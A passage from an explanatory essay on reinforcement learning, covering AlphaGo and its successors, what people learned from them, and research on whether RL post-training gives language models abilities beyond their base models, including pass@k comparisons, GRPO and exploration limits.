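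| Program | Learned from human games first? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The 40-day network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master provides the best test of Sutton's claim that human data is the wrong starting point. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but learned from human games first. In January 2017 it beat leading professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero later beat it 89–11. This result fits Sutton's view, but Master also differed from Zero in using hand-designed descriptions of the position and an earlier AlphaGo version's method of playing out trial games, so the match can't show how much of the difference came from the human games.

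The last row of the table shows how much AlphaGo Zero depended on search even after training. Without search, its network was slightly weaker than the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a program departing from human practice is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players are usually taught that such a move concedes too much territory. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui as saying that no experienced human player would ever have played it.

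A good model of human play has to give tiny probabilities to most of the 250 or so legal moves, so move 37's low probability is not very remarkable. Nearly all such unlikely moves are bad, and move 37 was unusual because AlphaGo rated it the best move. A program that only imitated people would hardly ever have played it, and a lower sampling temperature would have made it rarer still.

AlphaGo could find the move because its search was able to overrule the human model. In each simulation, the search follows the move with the highest total of Q, the average value found after that move so far, and a bonus:

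U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of simulations so far, and c is a constant. (This is AlphaGo Zero's version, which is almost identical to the original.) Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 10,000 simulations. An untried move with a P of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.01, while a move with a P of 0.3 that the search has tried 5,000 times has a bonus of 0.006. If their values are otherwise equal, the search tries the untried move next. As it tries that move more often, its choices depend more on the results and less on the original probability. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability.

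AlphaGo won the game, though one win does not show how much the move contributed. On Google DeepMind's page about AlphaGo, Lee says he had thought of the program as merely a machine for calculating probabilities, but decided it was creative when he saw this move. In Boden's terms the move was exploratory creativity, since it was surprising and apparently valuable but did not change the rules of Go. Experts asked to rate the move at that moment might well have discouraged it, but AlphaGo's self-play training had rewarded only wins, so no expert had to approve of a move in advance.

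### What people learned from the programs

Chess programs had beaten the best players since the 1990s, but the early ones relied on human chess knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. The program, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at chess without training on human games. It may therefore have learned things about chess that no person knew.

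Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to grandmasters. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept it only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

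Four current or former world champions tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles. All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. It later gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, an exchange that would have lost the game without that weakness. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and others "not natural".

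The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though top players do this anyway. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's. Even so, the results suggest that AlphaZero had gone beyond collective human knowledge in ways that experts could recognise and partly learn. The researchers selected concepts that could be taught, so the study reveals little about any that people could not follow.

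In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate the quality of each. The quality of play had been roughly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories, according to Scientific American's account of the study. Players also made previously unseen moves more often. Before AlphaGo, such moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones, but Shin and colleagues found that afterwards novel moves were associated with better decisions.

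A program of the kind that players now study also scored their play, so copying the moves it rates highest would raise their scores. Players may also have learned some of the new moves from the program rather than inventing them. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

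The change in openings was modest by historical standards. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018 but was soon changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared, whereas players in the 1930s had invented many. These findings are compatible with Shin's, because new moves can appear within an old family of openings and Shin's data end in 2021.

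Beheim's results also suggest that Ke Jie, then the world's top player, was too harsh on human play after he lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master. He said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports. AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, rediscovered corner sequences that professionals commonly play before it came to prefer unfamiliar variations. It also learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, surprisingly late. People seem to have been right about much of the opening, and the programs' advantage may come mostly from later in the game.

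### Known rules, cheap play and an exact score

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it was given the complete rules, so it could compute the position any move would lead to. A computer could also easily play millions of games, and the rules gave each finished game an exact score without human judgment.

Another advantage of self-play is that one side wins even when both players are terrible. So AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first random games, and its opponent improved as fast as it did. A program that tried to prove difficult theorems by writing random symbols might never succeed, and would then have nothing to learn from.

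MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, could plan without being given the rules. One part of its network turned the board, or the screen of a video game, into an internal state. A second part predicted how an action would change that state and what reward would follow. A third part estimated the best moves and the likely result, as AlphaGo Zero's network had done. MuZero ran its tree search through these predicted states instead of real positions. Training adjusted all three parts so that their predictions matched the rewards, the results and the moves the search selected. The internal state only had to support those predictions and did not have to reproduce the board or screen.

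MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and outscored earlier programs on a set of 57 Atari video games. It still needed exact scores and a practical way to generate large amounts of play. Its main version used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A variant that reused old data needed 200 million frames, or about 39 days. The simulator that ran each game also still applied the real rules to determine what happened after every move.

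MuZero is therefore a counterexample to Sutton's remark about learning a model and planning with it, if the remark is taken literally. Javed's narrower claim, about abstractions that a system discovers for itself, is harder to assess. MuZero's internal states are arguably such abstractions, since nobody specified what they should contain. But MuZero planned one board move or a few video frames at a time, not in larger units such as "defend this corner" or "find the key". It also learned a separate model for each game, and it could restart a game whenever it lost.

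## Does reinforcement learning add abilities that the base model lacked?

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, so almost all of its skill must have come from self-play. A language model is trained on trillions of tokens before RL begins, which makes it much harder to tell where its later abilities come from. RL may enable the model to solve problems it could not have solved before, or it may only make the model give its best answers more often, in which case pretraining still determines what it can do. Since 2025, researchers have debated this largely using pass@k, a test that gives the model many attempts at each problem before and after RL.

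### One attempt and many

In RL with verifiable rewards, the evaluator is an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of tests for code. A correct response scores 1 and any other scores 0, whatever reasoning led to it. A common algorithm called GRPO compares several responses to the same problem with each other. It gives each response an advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight responses are correct, each of those two gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

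Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, one attempt | 2% | 90% |
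| Second problem, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 1.5% | 45% |
| Average, 32 attempts | 38% | 50% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer because it is thirty times as likely to be right. But the base model can solve both problems, given enough attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer, while the trained model can solve only one. The base model is ahead from 48 attempts onwards. RL can cause this kind of loss because the same parameters produce both answers. If one approach works on most of the training problems, RL may strengthen it until the model no longer tries the approach the second problem needs.

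### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions that had gone through RL. The mathematics problems ranged from school word problems to AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and the models had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts.

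The results for programming and visual reasoning were similar, although RL there had started from already fine-tuned models rather than base models. When Yue and colleagues ran RL themselves, the share of training problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, but its pass@256 kept falling. Six RL algorithms performed about equally well. With each, the trained model's success rate in one attempt was over 40 percentage points below the base model's in 256 attempts, so RL was far from making full use of what the base model could already do.

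RL models give less varied answers, which hurts them when they get many attempts. This only partly explained the base model's lead, which remained even when the researchers raised the RL model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL introduces no fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model sets the limit. The pass@k curves are good evidence of this for the models they tested. Their analysis of perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, is less convincing. For two AIME problems, they found that the RL model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical responses. But perplexity averages over all the tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only about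 1.4%. A solution can therefore have low perplexity even though the base model would almost never produce it.

Imitation, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, its whole pass@k curve rose clearly above the base model's. One would expect the opposite from Sutton's view of the two methods. But DeepSeek had used RL to train R1, so RL may have contributed to what the Qwen model copied.

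Even if the base model limits what RL can achieve, that limit is not the same as a human limit. Some of the chess models outplayed everyone in their training data through imitation and low-temperature sampling alone. If RL only made such a model more reliable, the model would still play better than the best of those players.

If RL mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, similar gains should be possible without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) found that sampling from a sharpened base model can match RL. The method sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of each next word. Suppose a model opens with word A 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, and opens with B 60% of the time and splits evenly between three continuations. A temperature of 0.5 reduces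 the chance of opening with A to 31%, because B is the likelier first word. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the complete responses raises it to 57%, because the most probable response begins with A. Where this method matches RL, a higher score after RL is not evidence of a new ability.

### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that earlier comparisons had used the wrong problems. If a base model can already solve most of a benchmark within k attempts, RL has little to add and does little to encourage a new skill. So they invented 25 functions that transform strings of letters, for instance by reordering them, and gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16.

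The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on each function separately. The model solved examples with the function's definition provided, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definition removed, so that it had to learn what each function name meant. In the second stage, they used RL to train it on problems such as applying func_2 to the output of func_16, rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

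| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. The skill carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew Countdown's basic operations, but had practised combining steps only on strings, solved 35% of the three-number problems.

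On easy problems, RL mainly made the model choose answers it could already find. On harder problems, where the starting model's pass@k was near zero, RL raised pass@k substantially. Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark with many easy problems hides this gain. That would explain why the base and RL curves in the earlier comparisons meet at large k. It would not explain why the base models then overtake the RL models, which can only happen if RL made the models less likely to solve some problems.

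It is also unclear how new the skill was. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that it is hard to tell whether a large pretrained model has learned to combine skills or has strengthened a pattern it already learned in pretraining. Llama's pretraining data presumably included a lot of code with one function inside another.

Other experiments also show that RL needs existing skills to build on, but their results differ on how much the model must already be able to do. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used invented biographies to test whether a model could combine facts stored in its weights with new facts in the prompt. RL produced new combined strategies only if the model had first mastered using each kind of fact separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that mastering separate skills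 was not enough. RL on chains of three to five sub-problems brought no improvement when the model had practised only individual sub-problems, but large improvements when earlier training had included some two-part chains.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate mathematical skills rarely enabled models to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills does not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. Neither result contradicts Yuan and colleagues, whose model also did badly after RL on single functions.

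The disagreement with *Select and Improve* may depend on whether the model ever succeeds by chance. A model can occasionally get a pair of functions right without having learned to combine them, and RL can reinforce that success, but the model may fail every time on a chain of five sub-problems and never earn a reward. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found evidence for this in small language models. Models that could reliably carry out every step still sometimes failed to improve when training produced no complete solution, and a modest number of examples of the steps combined was enough for RL to start working.

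*OMEGA* also included problems that required a qualitatively different strategy. These problems are about as close as these experiments come to Boden's transformational creativity. After RL, accuracy on them stayed near zero in most settings.

### Solutions that the base model almost never finds

Abdulsalam and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Such claims are hard to check in an ordinary language model, because a solution that looks new may just be rare, or may appear somewhere in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all the pretraining data themselves.

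The artificial language has 20 letters and rules for replacing a letter with a longer string. In pretraining, a small model learned to predict random chains of steps, each applying one rule forwards or backwards. During RL, it had to reduce a word to a single letter by applying the rules backwards, using at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, writing out every step would have exceeded this limit by one to four steps, so the model had to merge steps. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", it could go directly from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no merged steps.

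Before RL, with 1,024 attempts, the model solved 62.5% of the problems whose ordinary solution fitted within the limit. It solved 18.75% of those whose ordinary solution was one step too long, 6.25% when it was two steps too long, and none when it was three or four steps too long. After RL, the model could solve problems at these hardest levels within 16 attempts. Merged steps started to become common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500. By the end, most of them repeated merges the model had found earlier.

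The reward depended on the final letter and the format, not on whether each step was valid, so the model could also succeed by making up rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step and found that RL kept invalid steps rare, but fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts did not, and the fine-tuned model's results soon stopped improving. Unlike fine-tuning, GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the successes and in both failures. Fine-tuning copies the step along with the rest of the successful attempt, whereas GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common among the failures.

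The results of RL still depended on the pretraining data. Models developed merged steps sooner if their pretraining data often contained several reductions in a row. A model that had seen about as many reductions, but fewer in a row, did much worse.

The researchers then ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. The model was first fine-tuned on demonstrations of how to remove one gate at a time from a logic circuit, then had to simplify circuits within 128 tokens. Before RL, it rarely solved the circuits that required merged steps, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each, and a check found every step in these solutions valid. It also applied one simplification that training had never required, in seven of the nine circuits where it was useful. It never used another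 simplification, with a different structure, that would have helped in 11 circuits.

This is the clearest evidence that RL can do more than make a model's existing solutions more frequent. But "hard" here means too long for the token limit. The model learned to do in one step what it could already do in several. That is a real skill and a common part of human expertise, but it is not the same as finding an idea that the problem requires. The comparison with Qwen also uses the fine-tuned model as its baseline. The original model may have been able to merge steps, and training it on one gate at a time may have suppressed this ability.

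### RL before pretraining is finished

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, offer a different explanation for the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. They pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied RL to them. In the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on school word problems at one attempt (pass@1) from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose too. When they first fine-tuned a copy on worked solutions, as developers usually do, RL still improved pass@1 but slightly reduced pass@32. They concluded that the fine-tuning causes the narrowing, perhaps because a model explores less when it has already seen solutions to the same questions.

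This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues mostly applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics comparisons and still found narrowing. Their base models' pretraining data may have included many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect. Thirty-two attempts are also too few to rule out a loss. In the two-problem example, RL raises pass@32 from 38% to 50%, even though the trained model can no longer solve one of the problems at all.

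The early gains were not dependable either. Some runs on copies trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported results exclude those runs. Direct RL was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the gain from RL far more than quadrupling the model's size did. Fine-tuning on about 23 worked solutions per problem, instead of one, beat RL when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. The varied solutions apparently gave the model approaches that it did not find on its own.

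### Is one success in a million an ability?

A model that gets many attempts may sometimes be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right answer to 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on AIME problems that the base model solved in under 5% of its attempts. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six. For the RL model the figure was four of six. Luck seems to explain few of the base model's successes, and hardly any in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

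No number of failed attempts can prove that a model is incapable of solving a problem. A model that fails a problem 1,024 times may still have a success rate of up to about 1 in 340, at 95% confidence. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of 32 problems, which puts its average success rate on them below about 1 in 11,000. A language model's success rate is practically never zero, because the model gives some probability to nearly every sequence of tokens. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually find a correct solution.

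Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to count only what a model can produce within a realistic budget. On their definition, RL creates a capability if it brings something new within that budget. They also show why it says little to claim that RL "only reweights" what the base model does. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, and the ideal result of RL is then

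q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where p(y) is the base model's probability for a response y, q(y) is its probability after RL, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This is a reweighting by construction. But if β is 0.05, correct responses score 1 and all others score 0, a correct solution with a probability of one in a million would end up with a probability of 99.8%. Real training falls short of this because it has to find the solution before it can reinforce it.

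A one-in-a-million success is useful only if someone or something can recognise it. A developer with a proof checker could run a million attempts and keep the proof that passes, but nobody could reliably pick the right answer to a medical question out of a million.

Higher reliability can also let a model complete longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 2% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 10^34 attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about once in eight attempts. RL that only made individual steps more reliable would therefore let the model complete tasks that it previously had almost no chance of completing, and pass@k on short problems would not show this.

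### From small models to frontier systems

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most trained on fairly small sets of problems with short, checkable answers. Leading developers have larger models and far more computing power for RL, and they train on tasks with tools and feedback at each step. Yue and colleagues suggest that more RL and interaction of this kind might produce new abilities, and Bansal and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for frontier models.

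The positive results probably generalise better than the negative ones. If RL can teach a model with 4 billion parameters to merge steps that it had almost never merged, there is no obvious reason it could not do the same for a larger one. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may reflect the methods of early 2025, since other researchers got different results by changing the tasks, the length of training or the starting point. RL's dependence on pretraining appears in so many of these experiments that it probably holds for frontier models too, although a larger model would have more skills for RL to combine.

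Outsiders usually cannot check whether RL added abilities to a frontier model, because the leading companies rarely release the base models behind their products. Even if such a model proved an open problem, that would not settle the question, since the crucial idea could have come from pretraining, from RL or from a search program around the model. A developer could provide much better evidence by publishing the model's pass@k before and after RL, on problems written after its pretraining cutoff.

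## When does reinforcement learning find a solution the model rarely tries?

RL strengthens solutions that the model produces during training. A base model gives most of its probability to what people usually write, so it may produce an unusual solution only once in ten thousand attempts, or once in a billion. RL can make that solution common only if the training objective favours it despite its rarity and the search finds it often enough.

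### What the objective allows

Developers who penalise a model for moving away from the base model train it to maximise

E[r(y)] − β × E[log(q(y) / p(y))]

where p and q again give a response's probability before and after RL, r is its reward and β sets the penalty. At the best possible q, shifting a little probability from one response to another no longer raises the total. This happens when r(y) − β log(q(y) / p(y)) is the same for every response, which gives the previous section's formula, q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

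If correct answers score 1 and all others score 0, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.04 as a more typical value of β, and at that value the factor is about 72 billion.

| Probability of a correct answer before RL | After ideal training, β = 0.1 | After ideal training, β = 0.04 |
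|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.69 | above 0.999 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 | above 0.999 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00002 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strong penalty can therefore keep a very rare solution rare even if it is correct, but a penalty of typical strength has little effect. Some recent methods drop the penalty, so the objective favours the highest-scoring answer, however unlikely the model was to produce it at first.

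But real training has to find a solution before it can reinforce it, and for rare solutions this is usually the tighter limit.

### Groups that carry no signal

As the previous section explained, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The same is true if every attempt succeeds. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is

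1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out. The chance is highest when the model solves the problem half the time. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and groups of 16, only about 0.16% of groups carry a signal, or one in 625.

A rare success has a strong effect. One success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, while each failure gets −0.26. But the model may have to work through hundreds of groups before this happens, and meanwhile its usual approach keeps earning rewards in other groups.

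### How many successes does RL need?

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues answered this question for a small puzzle world in which they controlled how often the model would try the right action. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. When the key fails, the player can't tell whether the cause is bad luck or a changed lock. One failure raises the probability of a changed lock from 5% to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. The hammer is the better choice once this probability passes about 44%, so the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

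The researchers trained models with about 10 million parameters on 9 million games by a scripted player, who switched tools with exactly these probabilities. The models copied the player's hedging and gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. RL changed these figures to 10% and 77%, which made the better choice more likely in both situations. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but here the reward determined which choice became more likely.

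Next, they made switching rare by filling most of the training games with a player who kept using the key for too long. When the remaining games showed the switch in one of every 23 decisions made after two failures, nine of ten RL runs with small groups learned to switch. When they showed it in at most one of every 232, none of 90 runs did. RL even reduced the small probability that the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

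The models usually learned to switch tools on every obstacle or on none. Across 210 runs, each tested on nine pairs of obstacles and tools, they learned to switch on all nine pairs in 53 runs, on none in 138, and on some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during RL, yet the probability that it would switch there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures. The rarity of a solution can therefore mislead us about whether RL will find it, since the model may learn the skill behind it on other problems.

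The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated from the base model before RL began. A run had a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups expected, an even chance with about 35, and a nine-in-ten chance with about 80.

The number of successful attempts was a weaker predictor, because a second success in the same group adds little to the first. Nine of ten runs learned to switch with 102,400 attempts in groups of 4, but only one did with the same number in groups of 256, although the model found the hammer about as often. Restarting from the base model also hurt, because each restart discarded any progress the run had made.

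The count also explained the earlier failures. When the researchers gave RL four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in one of 232 decisions, almost exactly as predicted. They estimate that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of being learned, though they did not test this.

The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and training recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed, and a strong penalty for moving away from the base model raised that number by about half. Still, across all 13 recipes, the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of attempts or problems did. The largest model in these runs had only 85 million parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters could not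 play whole games well enough for RL.

If larger models behave similarly, some of the conflicting results in the previous section may be due to chance and differences in the amount of training. Near the threshold, two teams could run the same experiment once each and disagree about whether RL had taught the model a new skill.

### Coverage and the cost of search

A cleverer algorithm than GRPO might need fewer attempts. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separated two costs: how many responses the evaluator has to score, and how many responses the algorithm has to sample from the model. An algorithm that deliberately looks for informative responses can keep the first number small even when good answers are rare. They proved that the second number has a floor, which in the worst case is roughly the smaller of

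C and exp(R / β)

Here R is the highest possible reward, and C is the largest factor by which the ideal trained model raises the probability of any response. If the base model gives the best answer a probability of one in a million and the ideal trained model gives it nearly 1, C is about a million. The exponential term comes from the penalty, which limits how far the ideal model can move from the base model.

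C is larger when the base model has poorer coverage, meaning that it gives less probability to good answers. The proof assumes that training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, and that the algorithm learns about the model by sampling from it. The floor remains even if the algorithm also samples from partly trained models.

This matters most where scoring is expensive. A model that proposes chemical experiments could generate a million candidates on a computer, and a good exploration algorithm might choose a few hundred to test in the laboratory. That would save experiments, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that the algorithm could also avoid generating the million candidates.

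In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that next-token prediction during pretraining tends to improve coverage, but that a lower loss does not guarantee better coverage. They proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes N attempts and an evaluator picks the best. For GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

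Suppose that, on 100 problems, model A gives each correct answer half the probability it has in the data. Model B matches the data on 99 of them but gives the last answer a billionth of that probability. The average gap in log probability is 0.69 for A and about 0.21 for B, so B has the lower loss. But A is the better starting point for finding all 100 answers, because B will almost never produce the last one. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a graph reasoning task, where a model's coverage could get worse even as it matched the data more closely. More training on human text may therefore improve a model's predictions while making some solutions harder to find.

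### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a stronger result about RL when the evaluator scores only the finished response. They make three main assumptions:

- The network's features are fixed, and training adjusts only a final linear layer.
- Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which consists of N tokens with k options for each.
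- Some setting of the final layer ranks every correct next token above the alternatives by a definite margin.

If the base model produces the correct response with probability α, the number of responses RL has to score grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. When the base model does no better than guessing, α is 1/k^N for a response of N symbols with k options each. For a response of 20 digits, α is one in 10^20, which is far too rare to find by trial and error.

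The overall error rate depends on the prompts where the base model does worst. Suppose that on 5% of prompts the correct response has a probability below one in a million. In the worst case, getting the error rate clearly below 5% would take more than a million scored responses. The researchers call this the base model barrier, and they proved that changing the pretraining algorithm cannot remove it in general. In the worst case, a base model avoids it only if it was trained on enough labelled examples to have a low error rate already.

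Scoring the response as the model writes it greatly reduces the number of tries needed. If an evaluator confirms each correct digit in the 20-digit example, the model needs at most ten tries per digit, or 200 in all. In the theorem, the exponential k^N likewise falls to a number that grows in proportion to N × k. The base model then only has to assign reasonable probability to each correct next step, which is much easier than assigning it to the whole response.

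The theorem probably overstates the difficulty of most real tasks. A mathematical problem usually has many correct proofs, each with many possible wordings, so the chance of finding a correct proof is the sum of the chances of producing each version. Real RL also changes a network's features. And because the theorem is a worst-case result, it covers tasks in which solving some problems does not help with others. In the puzzle world, however, the models learned to switch tools on an obstacle where they had never tried switching. The barrier is most relevant to problems with one long solution, no reward along the way and little in common with easier problems. Self-play in Go avoids it because every game has a winner, even when both players are very weak.

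### Help from a teacher

When a model never solves a problem, developers can show it part of what it is missing. Cai and colleagues did this in three rounds with five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times, to find which ones it solved easily, rarely or never. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the edge of the trained model's ability. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions and ran GRPO on a mix of problems that it still solved in some attempts.

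On two years of AIME and a broader set of mathematics problems, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The gains varied by model and test. A Llama model did not improve on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 more than doubled, from 23% to 50%. On the other two tests, Qwen3-8B did better with ordinary RL than with the curriculum.

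The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from RL, because it included no models that received only the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model expands the range of problems a model can solve. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model built for mathematical reasoning solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 17% in 256 attempts. If the test cut off long solutions or rejected their format, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit or use the required format.

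A teacher can bring a model up to what the teacher knows, but nobody can write a worked solution to an unsolved problem, which is where a teacher would be most useful.

### Show the board instead of the moves

Language models normally choose each step by reading everything they have written so far. A Go program instead receives the current board position, which contains nearly everything that matters for the next move. Researchers call such a summary a Markov state. Yuan and Xie (2026) argue in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* that the lack of Markov states helps explain why reinforcement learning often adds so little to language models.

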